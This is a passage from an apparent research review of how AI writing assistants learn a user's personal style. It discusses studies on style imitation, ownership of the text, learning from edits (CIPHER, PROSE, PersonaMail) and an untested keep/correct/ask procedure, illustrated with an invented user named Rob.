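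Participants also differed in whether they preferred plainer writing. One cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" down to "an amazing man", while others added stock phrases such as "She will forever be a part of our lives". The participant chose to add that sentence to a tribute, though an editor with good taste might delete it. A system that removes clichés from everything it writes would be applying a general standard of good prose that the user may not share.

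### Why the ratings and the measurements disagree

**Participants may have missed what the model left behind.** They removed the dashes, a well-known sign of AI text, more often than the less well-known words. The researchers also cite evidence that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are better at spotting AI text, so many participants may have lacked that skill. But people can notice some loss of voice, since heavy users of AI in the essay experiment described earlier said that their essays were much less in their own voice. It's also possible that participants noticed a word like "understanding" in a condolence letter and saw nothing wrong with it.

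**The program may measure things that participants don't care about.** Few people who want a eulogy to sound like them think about the spaces after their commas. A second style embedding also placed the edited texts closer to AI writing, by a larger margin (*g* = −2.30), so the result doesn't depend on one program. But programs that learn style by identifying authors could share a bias towards features that distinguish people but don't matter to them. The two embeddings also produced opposite results on whether the drafts started out closer to the style of white participants or of others, so neither is reliable for small groups.

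These explanations call for different remedies. A writing program could highlight the traces if people miss them, but if people see them and don't mind, highlighting them would amount to telling users what they sound like. The researchers warn that such a tool could encroach on users' autonomy.

**Participants may have recognized an improved version of themselves.** The study neither proposes nor tests this interpretation, but there is some evidence for the general tendency. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch made photographs of people's faces more or less attractive. People were more likely to pick a flattering version out of a lineup as their own face. They showed the same bias with a friend's face, but not with that of someone they hardly knew. Writers might similarly accept a slightly more eloquent text as typical of them.

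One result of the post-editing study fits this idea. The more participants thought a text sounded like them, the more willing they were to use it. The correlation was 0.774, far higher than the correlation with measured style. Perhaps "this sounds like me" partly means "I would be happy to have written this". However, participants answered both questions on the same page about the same text, which tends to make answers agree. The face results also suggest that a flattering text should beat an accurate one, but the edited texts only tied with the unaided ones. A better test would be to correct the slips in people's unaided writing and ask them which version sounds more like them.

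**Participants may have judged the work they had done.** They supplied the content of each text, spent several minutes deciding what to keep, and rated it right afterwards, knowing where it came from. They didn't have to recognize their own voice, and may have called a text their own because they remembered shaping it. The study can't rule this out, and professional writers describe their own voice in similar terms.

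### What professional writers mean by an authentic voice

*It was 80% me, 20% AI* is based on interviews with 19 professional writers in genres from poetry to horror. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words in an editor where GPT-4 offered around five suggestions whenever they asked. The model had a sample of the writer's work to imitate in only one of the two sessions. The researchers told the writers about this difference after both sessions were over.

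The writers first explained what makes writing authentic, and 16 of the 19 referred to their inner life, such as their emotions, their experiences or how strongly they believed in the work. One thought authenticity depends on whether authors "feel comfortable having their names behind the work", which is close to the endorsed target. Another wanted to produce work that readers could recognize without seeing the name on it, which requires regular habits. For a third, authenticity included challenging one's own biases and "constantly reshaping your worldview" through writing, which a system would hinder if it held that writer to last year's habits.

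Most of the writers accepted AI-assisted work as authentic if they had contributed more to it than the AI had, but they didn't measure contributions by word count. One said the real contribution was "content gatekeeping", or actively deciding what goes into the text. By this standard, a passage can keep much of the AI's wording and still belong to the writer. A program that compares texts couldn't detect the writer's decision to keep a sentence, because that decision doesn't change the wording.

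This helps explain why people rated their edited vows so highly, but it makes authenticity depend on how carefully the gatekeeper reads. People sometimes accept suggestions only because they don't disagree with them. Someone who accepts a whole page this way has, in a sense, decided what goes in, but the page is weak evidence of what they would have written or what they would approve of on reflection.

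### Preferring a tool and using it more

Most of the 19 writers preferred the personalized version. They said its suggestions took less work to adapt to their own voice, and that they could concentrate on new content. One compared it to "a partner that energizes you", and the generic version to someone who keeps making suggestions you don't like. The writers gave these reasons after learning which version had used their sample, and this may have influenced their answers.

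But the logs show no reliable difference between the preferred version and the other in how often they asked for suggestions or accepted them. The estimated acceptance rate was 2 percentage points lower with personalization, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With only 19 writers, the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

Some writers worried about what would happen if people accepted more suggestions. Many felt they had contributed more with the generic tool, because they had to rewrite what it gave them. A writer has no reason to reconsider a suggestion that already sounds right. The more experienced writers thought beginners would be most at risk, since they haven't yet settled on a style and might adopt the model's version of it.

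The researchers then asked 30 keen readers to judge work by six of the writers. Each reader saw a passage the writer had produced alone and one written with each version of the tool. The readers rated, on a five-point scale, how well the assisted passages preserved the author's voice. The personalized passages averaged 3.30 and the generic ones 3.37, with no reliable difference between them. The readers didn't know the authors and had only one short solo passage for comparison, so they had little basis for noticing a missing habit. Marta, who has read hundreds of Rob's emails, might do better. Still, if personalization improved the experience of writing, these readers didn't detect that improvement in the finished text.

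### Help with becoming a better writer

Of the 19 writers, 17 would personalize an AI using only samples of their own work. They evidently wanted it to know how they write, but many didn't want it mainly to produce more text like that. They asked for help before writing, such as with research and collecting related ideas, and for feedback afterwards on how readers might react. They preferred to learn from its suggestions and apply the lessons in their own sentences. The researchers conclude that personalization should support writers' growth.

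Professional writers had raised similar doubts before. In 2022, a group of them tried Wordcraft, an AI editor for writing stories, and one saw little use in a copy of his own style. Models were much weaker then, but a better imitation wouldn't address his doubt, because he could already write in that style himself.

This objection applies mainly to people who write for its own sake. Rob doesn't want to get better at writing scheduling emails, and getting notes on how to improve his apology to Marta would waste his time. A system that copied his style would be useful to him because it would save him typing. It would be less useful for a wedding speech, where he might want to write better than he usually does.

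The 81 people in the post-editing study weren't professional authors. Most were happy to let a model write the first draft even when style mattered, but some preferred to write alone. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to originality, and the reason they gave was that the drafts were clichéd or unoriginal. Those who preferred editing gave more weight to saving effort and to drafts that reliably included their details. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how much weight they gave to style, so a model that imitated people better might not persuade those who write alone to use it. They may want more interesting drafts, whatever the style.

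The study also asked people which parts of their identity they wanted their writing to show. White participants tended to be neutral about showing their race or ethnicity, while the others were more divided, with some wanting to show it and others wanting to hide it. Because personal style can carry signs of a person's background, a system that copies all of someone's habits may reveal what they would rather keep private. Another person could have very similar writing samples but be proud of what those habits show, which a system may remove if it replaces them with standard prose.

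### Whether a sample makes the text feel like one's own

*Who Owns the Text?* asked 176 people about *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a text is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. The gain mentioned earlier from a writing sample, about 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, is an average over three tasks, including an email that everybody wrote without AI. The next table shows each task separately, using estimates from the study's statistical model.

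| Task | Ownership without a sample | Ownership with a sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 5.58 | 5.68 | 0.10 |
| Proposal, generic suggestions | 4.43 | 4.77 | 0.34 |
| Cover letter, suggestions from an AI "coach" | 4.35 | 5.21 | 0.86 |

Only the difference for the cover letter is statistically reliable, and it is substantial. Without a sample, people felt 1.23 points less ownership of the letter than of the email they had written alone. With a sample, the gap was only 0.47 points. The letter differed from the proposal in genre and in having a coach called Emma, so we can't tell from the study which of these made the sample more useful. People may care more about their voice when describing themselves to an employer.

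GPT-4o reduced each sample to a five-point summary of the person's style, and the program added this summary to its instructions. The summary would probably have omitted a misspelling such as "definately".

Such a summary can also lead the model to write in the wrong style when the sample comes from a different register. One participant supplied a short story about the joy of gardening. The cover letter the model then wrote for them, to a software company, described a tool that improved user engagement as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". The style came from the participant's own writing, but few people would want it in a job application.

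The four questions about ownership covered how much the person felt they owned the content, how responsible they felt for it, and how strong their personal and emotional connections to it were. They didn't cover whether the text sounded like its writer, and a person can feel ownership of text that doesn't sound like them. Rob felt fully responsible for the formal email to Marta, which is partly why he winced at it.

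An older study found no such help from personalization. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues ran two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 helped to write personal texts such as postcards. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often didn't credit the AI when publishing it. Personalizing the text made no difference to this effect. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* takes this result as a sign that personalized AI may add little to ownership. In the experiments by Draxler and colleagues, people did feel more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

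The two studies may be compatible. GPT-3 was a much weaker model than GPT-4o and may have imitated people too poorly for them to feel a difference. Participants in the later study also had a great deal of influence, since they wrote most of each text themselves and accepted suggestions one sentence at a time. A suggestion in the wrong style stands out more among the writer's own sentences than in a postcard written mostly by a model. This is only a plausible guess, because no experiment has yet varied both the quality of the imitation and the amount people write.

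The Ghostwriter Effect shows that people put their names to texts that don't feel like theirs. Developers of systems that write in a person's name therefore can't treat a signature, or a click on "send", as a sign that the user recognizes the text as their own. Participants were also more willing to say that a ghostwriter owned the text when they believed the ghostwriter was human, so the feeling of ownership depends partly on who people think helped them.

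### What "sounds like me" measures

When a writer says that a text sounds like them, their answer probably reflects the wording, the content they supplied, the control they had, and whether they would be willing to send it. A style embedding compares only the wording. The answer is best treated as a report that nothing in the text struck the writer as foreign. Such a report is useful, because Rob would have rejected "sincerely apologize" if a program had asked him whether it sounded like him. But many different texts could pass the same test.

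Writers' judgments of whether a text sounds like them are weak support for copying habitual writing, since people gave the highest rating to texts that were measurably closer to a machine's style than to their own. Writers could also reject a faithful copy. Rob doesn't know that half of his emails open with "just wanted to", and if a program showed him ten of those emails in a row, he might protest that he doesn't write like that.

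It doesn't establish that a person endorses a text either. The next table gives an invented example of each combination for Rob.

| | He would send it after reflection | He wouldn't send it after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **It sounds like him** | The corrected lower-case email to Marta | His first draft, with "definately" and both exclamation marks |
| **It doesn't sound like him** | A stern letter to his landlord, in language a lawyer suggested | The formal apology to Marta |

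Rob may want the letter to the landlord because it doesn't sound like him, and Ana might want a job application in flawless English for the same reason. A system that reproduced their usual voices in these cases would serve both of them badly.

Researchers who want to know which target a text meets should therefore ask separately whether it sounds like the writer, whether the writer feels responsible for it, and whether the writer would send it to a particular person. To test recognition properly, they could return to participants some weeks after a study like the one with the vows and show them unaided texts, edited drafts and imitations, all unlabeled and based on the same invented details. Participants who still claimed the edited drafts as their own writing would be judging the style rather than remembering the editing.

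## Learning from edits, descriptions and questions instead of samples alone

A sample of Rob's writing records what he wrote, but not what he would change. A system can also learn from his edits to its drafts, from a description of his style that he can read and correct, and from his answers to questions. Each of these takes more of his time than handing over old emails, so it is worth doing only if it brings the system closer to the writing he endorses.

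### How a system can learn from edits

An edit records both the phrase Rob rejected and the one he preferred. His old emails contain only the phrases he used, so DITTO has to generate the rejected ones.

Edits can help show whether a user types in lower case because he likes the look or because it saves keystrokes. His old emails can't show this. If he removes the capitals from a draft, he is using extra keystrokes to get lower case, so he probably likes the look.

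Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework for learning from edits called PRELUDE. In each round, the user asks for a text, the program drafts it, and the user revises the draft. The program's goal is to keep the total cost of these revisions low:

*C* = Δ(*y*₁, *y*₁′) + Δ(*y*₂, *y*₂′) + … + Δ(*y*_T, *y*_T′).

Here *y*₁ is the first draft, *y*₁′ is the user's revision of it, and *T* is the number of rounds. Δ is the edit distance, which Gao and colleagues count in pieces of words instead of characters, though this example uses whole words. If Rob changes "I wanted to sincerely apologize for missing our call" to "sorry for missing our call", he deletes four words and replaces one, so Δ is 5. Deleting only "sincerely" and changing "figures" to "numbers" each give a Δ of 1, though he cares much more about deleting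 "sincerely". Edit distance measures how much work an edit takes, which can be very different from how much the edit matters to him.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, works like this:

1. The program compares the new request with past ones and finds the most similar. In the tests it retrieved either one or five.
2. It looks up the preferences it stored with those requests, which are short descriptions in words. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
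3. It writes a draft with this description in the prompt.
4. The user revises the draft, and the program calculates the cost.
5. If the cost is above a small threshold, a language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise, the program keeps the description it has just used.
6. It stores the description with the request.

After Rob's edit, CIPHER might store "prefers short, plain apologies" and use it the next time he apologizes. But CIPHER finds preferences by searching for similar requests, so if he next apologizes to a client, it could retrieve a preference he holds only for Marta.

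Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails for 200 rounds each, with GPT-4 simulating the user. They gave the simulated user a hidden preference for each kind of source material. Emails about a personal problem, for example, had to be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Without this check, it edited every draft.

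| Method | Total edit cost, summaries | Total edit cost, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for every kind of text | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (the best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| GPT-4 given the hidden preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73 percent for emails. Using one description for every kind of text worked worse for summaries than learning nothing. This is a reason to keep Rob's preferences for writing to Marta separate from his preferences for writing to clients, though his preferences probably differ from each other less than the simulated ones did.

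A draft that needs little editing doesn't prove that the description behind it is right. The version of CIPHER that led to the least editing produced a description closer to the correct hidden preference than to the other three for only 36 percent of emails, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### What happened with real people

Unlike GPT-4, people get tired of editing and don't always edit for the same reason. Gao and colleagues had a few people edit summaries, but told them which preference to follow. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (June 2026), Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both GPT-4o and people as users. The users had to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers.

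The study compared two learning methods with a program that learned nothing. One method put the user's last five edits into the prompt, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. After one round with simulated users, both methods did better than the program that learned nothing, but then they stopped improving. With human users, the method that used recent edits brought no reliable improvement between the first summary and the tenth.

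The running list did appear to help, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. It comes from only eight people, who all seemed to be cutting sentences without rewriting anything. This version of the program was also slower, which may have driven away the participants who cared most about the task. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method benefited people.

People also edited differently from GPT-4o. Their revised summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. A model can easily get the reason for an edit wrong. One participant shortened a summary of NotebookLM, a Google research tool, and happened to remove its release dates. From this one revision, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including "consistent use of present tense" and a lack of imagery, but the participant may only have wanted a shorter text.

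The experiment isn't a direct test of CIPHER, because neither method retrieved preferences by context. The final sample was only 30 people, who wrote for an audience the researchers had chosen and not in their own names. But it shows that reductions in editing measured with a simulated user may not carry over to real users.

### What an unedited passage shows

CIPHER treats a draft with few or no edits as confirmation of the preference description used to write it. Rob sent the formal apology to Marta without changing a word, so CIPHER would count it as a success. The next time he apologized, CIPHER would retrieve whatever description had led to "sincerely apologize".

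People may leave a passage unchanged because they approve of it, don't care or aren't paying attention. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 people who had finished implausibly fast, then another 16 who had made no changes to the first summary, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. Under CIPHER, the lack of edits would have counted as satisfaction. Either interpretation could be wrong for some of the 16, though including them didn't change how the three methods compared.

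Participants also rated each draft for suitability before they revised it. The correlation between this rating and the amount of editing was only −0.32, so the ratings explain about a tenth of the variance in editing. People made few changes to many drafts they hadn't rated highly, which fits the low editing rates among the 1,501 writers.

None of these studies tested ways to tell the explanations apart, but some methods seem promising. If Rob changes "figures" to "numbers", he has evidently read that sentence, so the words he kept in it are better evidence of what he prefers than an untouched paragraph is. If he removed "sincerely" from five drafts but left it in a sixth, he was probably in a hurry. A program could find out whether he is indifferent between two phrases by offering each several times and checking whether he ever changes one to the other.

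*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) raises two further problems with learning from edits. A user may leave a draft that meets 65 percent of their preferences unedited, just as they would one that meets all of them, so the program gets no feedback showing that it should improve. The draft also influences what the user writes. In the paper's tests, the simulated user therefore writes a separate version without seeing the draft. Few real users would do this, since anyone willing to write the whole email wouldn't need the draft.

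### Descriptions that the user can read

PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, uses writing samples but turns them into a written description. It uses whatever description it has from earlier samples to write its own version of a text the user wrote. A language model compares the two versions and revises the description to reduce the difference. PROSE then writes a new version from the revised description and repeats the process up to five times.

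The program next checks the description against the user's other samples. It splits the description into separate preferences, and a language model scores from −2 to 2 how strongly each relevant sample supports each one. The program then deletes any preference whose average score falls below a threshold, which was 0.5 for GPT-4o. The table illustrates this with invented scores for four of Rob's emails.

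| Inferred preference | Scores | Average | Result | Does Rob endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apostrophe out of "didn't" | 2, −2, −2, −2 | −1 | deleted | No |
| Spells "definitely" as "definately" | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | kept | No |
| Opens with "just wanted to" | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | kept | No |
| Writes in lower case | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | kept | Yes |

Checking Rob's samples against each other removes the slip but keeps the gap in skill and the tic, because it can identify his regular habits but not which of them he wants to keep.

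In the main tests, GPT-4o played users with preset preferences such as "be sharply critical". Scores were scaled so that a model with no information about the user would get 0 and a model given the true preferences would get 100. Texts written with PROSE's descriptions scored 73, and those written with a version of CIPHER adapted to samples scored 40. Putting the samples directly in the prompt scored 84, and using both the samples and PROSE's description scored 88. Sixteen people compared outputs for some of these preferences and favored the combination over samples alone 69.4 percent of the time.

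The descriptions were less impressive. When a language model rated how closely they matched the true preferences, PROSE's averaged 1.49 and CIPHER's 1.46, while the true preferences themselves scored 3.87. For emails, CIPHER's descriptions were slightly better than PROSE's. A description like this of Rob's preferences would probably get some things wrong and leave others out, and he would find the omissions harder to notice.

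Still, a readable description lets Rob remove a habit directly, which samples and fine-tuned models do not. If the description includes the line "opens with 'just wanted to'", he can delete it. A fine-tuned model has no such line because training spreads the habit across a very large number of internal settings.

Deleting a line may not be enough, though, because the best-scoring method in these tests also puts the user's samples in the prompt, and half of Rob's samples open with the phrase. The system would need an explicit instruction to avoid the phrase. It would also have to keep a record that Rob deleted the line, or it would infer the same habit from his next batch of emails. Gao and colleagues and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues both present it as an advantage that users can correct a description, but neither group tested whether users do so or whether it helps.

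### Correcting the description directly

GhostWriter, the editor that learns a style as the user types, is a better test of this. By default, it updates its description of the style after every 100 new characters, but users can stop the updates with a lock button to preserve a correction. They can also mark passages as liked or disliked and give a reason. Rob could mark "sincerely apologize" as disliked and add "sounds like a bank".

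Yeh and colleagues' 18 participants used these controls a good deal. Of the 6.71 style updates in an average task, 3.39 were automatic, 1.87 came from participants editing the description, and 1.45 were requested by pressing a button. Participants also marked about four passages per task as liked and three as disliked. They requested fewer updates in the second half of a task than in the first, but kept marking passages throughout.

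On a five-point scale, participants' average rating was 4.00 for feeling in control and 4.17 for the statement that the system was learning from them. Their sense of owning the result was lower, at 3.44. The study had no other system for comparison, and all participants worked at one large technology company, mostly in jobs that involve a lot of writing.

Even these people sometimes had trouble describing the style they wanted. One said "it was difficult to articulate a style that I wanted to replicate", and others asked for menus of options. This fits the earlier evidence that people describe their own preferences unreliably.

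The study shows that people will correct a system's description of a style, but the style often wasn't their own. In one task, they rewrote a travel article to match a client's blog. Someone who can describe how a travel blog should sound may not notice habits in their own writing, such as starting half their emails the same way. GhostWriter also kept only one style at a time, and several participants wanted more. Rob would need at least two, because otherwise a correction he made with Marta in mind would change his letters to clients.

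### Finding out what one wants by revising

Many people don't fully know what they want before they see a draft. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, watched eight people use existing AI tools to write difficult emails, such as ones asking for a raise or ending a collaboration. Some wrote long instructions and still left out things that mattered, such as what made a "best friend" so close. Others asked for a "polite" or "casual" email and discovered from the draft that this wasn't what they meant. Their goals became clearer as they revised.

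Some of their edits were the same every time. One participant always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting and wished the system would remember it.

The researchers then built PersonaMail, which has the user answer questions about the relationship with the recipient and the situation before it writes a draft. It divides the draft into parts, such as the opening and the justification, and offers alternatives for each. When the user edits something, it shows the question "Why did you make this change?" It stores the answer with the recipient, the occasion and both versions of the text, and can offer the same change in later emails.

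Asking people why they made an edit addresses the problem with the NotebookLM summary, where GPT-4o had to guess. One participant cut some overly grateful language from a draft asking a supervisor to extend a studentship by three months. The saved fix recorded that they wanted to express appreciation concisely, without an excessive tone. From the deletion alone, a program might have concluded that they didn't want to thank the supervisor at all.

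Sixteen people tested PersonaMail against the Gemini chatbot combined with Gmail. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts at 5.81 out of 7 on average and Gemini's at 4.31. The first email took longer to set up with PersonaMail, but later ones took just under nine minutes in total, compared with more than fifteen using Gemini. In these later emails, participants made about a third of their revisions by applying a saved fix.

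Everyone used Gemini first, however, so some of the gain may come from practice. The later PersonaMail tasks also resembled each other. The researchers chose this order because they worried that people would learn from PersonaMail's questions how to write better instructions for Gemini. That concern is reasonable, but the order means we can't separate PersonaMail's effect from the effect of practice. We also can't tell how much each feature contributed.

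An edit with a reason is stronger evidence of endorsement than an edit alone, because the user has to think about why the change matters. But participants in the PersonaMail study gave their ratings only in the same session. They also considered about eleven aspects of each situation with PersonaMail, compared with fewer than three when they wrote their own instructions. Some of these aspects may have been concerns they already had but hadn't put into words, while others may have seemed important only because the program listed them.

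### Questions that prompt reflection

PersonaMail's questions are mainly about a particular email. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use questions to help people work out a more general standard, which a language model then applies as a personal reward function.

The user names a value, such as respect. The program shows them a few varied examples of behavior, and they explain whether each one is respectful. A language model then guesses what their judgments depend on and suggests other things they might consider. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on the same system, the model guesses that the user wants a character to stay in its own orchard, then suggests also considering whether the character steals apples or helps pick up garbage. The user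 accepts or rejects these suggestions and can change their earlier answers.

Next, the program asks about the case it is least sure of. If *p* is the probability it gives to "respectful" and *q* the probability it gives to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

*U* is 0.1 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45, so the program would ask about the second case. By the same rule, it wouldn't ask Rob about spellings he obviously wants corrected.

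In the first study, 21 people used the program to define respectful behavior in a simple apple-picking game, then judged 50 new examples. The program's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version that collected judgments and explanations but didn't prompt reflection. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65 percent with reflection and 53 percent without.

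The program may have predicted people's answers better partly because it had influenced them. Several people in the first study revised their definition of respect after reading its suggestions, and they judged the test examples after their conversation with the program. That influence isn't necessarily bad, since a good question from a friend can also change someone's mind. But the accuracy figures can't show whether the conversation uncovered a standard people already had or helped them form a new one.

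Blair and colleagues didn't test the method on prose style. Most people have reasons for their views on respect and road safety, but Rob may have no reason for using two exclamation marks. The conversation also took about 16 minutes on average in the first study. That might be acceptable when someone first sets up a writing assistant, but not every time they send an email.

### Keep, correct or ask

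Rob could avoid most of that time if the program asked only about features that the other evidence doesn't settle. The following procedure is an illustration that combines ideas from these studies, and no one has tested it. It sorts each feature of a text into one of three groups:

- **Keep** a feature if the user has deliberately put it into drafts that lacked it.
- **Correct** a feature if it breaks a rule of spelling or grammar and the user's edits give no sign that they want it.
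- **Ask** about a feature if it is common in the user's writing but their edits don't show whether they want it.

Suppose the program has Rob's old emails and a record of his edits to earlier drafts. It ignores everything he left unedited, including the capitals in the formal apology. The table uses an invented record to show how the program would sort the five features of his first email to Marta.

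| Feature | Decision | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "definately" | Correct | A dictionary; he has never changed the correct spelling back |
| "didnt" | Correct | Edits: he has twice put the apostrophe in before sending |
| Lower-case letters | Keep for Marta | Edits: he has taken the capitals out of three drafts to her |
| "just wanted to" | Ask | His answer; the phrase is common in his emails, but he has never added it to a draft or removed it |
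| Two exclamation marks | Ask | His answer; he has sometimes deleted one and sometimes added one |

Rob has to answer two questions. For the first, the program shows him the line in its description about "just wanted to", along with the apology with and without the phrase, and asks which version he wants Marta to get. For the second, it shows him the email with two exclamation marks, one and none. If he drops the phrase and keeps one exclamation mark, the result is the email he endorsed. Without the record of his edits, the program would have had to ask a third question, about the lower case.

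The rules would give different results for other writers. Shaw would have taken the apostrophe out of "didn't" whenever a program put it in, so the program would soon have moved "didnt" from "correct" to "keep". Ana would get help with her tenses but keep the formal closing she adds to every draft.

The program shouldn't interrupt Rob between meetings, when he is most likely to pick whatever looks polished. It could keep his usual "just wanted to" and exclamation marks for now and ask him about them the next day. It could then apply his answers to later apologies to Marta, but not necessarily to a request to a stranger, where he might want the softer opening.

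The main risk is that a question can influence Rob's answer, for instance by embarrassing him into dropping the phrase. The program could reduce this risk by showing him the two versions without mentioning how often he uses the phrase, and by asking again a month later. It would also need to limit how often it asks, because a real email has far more than five features. Two questions a week might be reasonable, starting with the habits that appear in the most emails.
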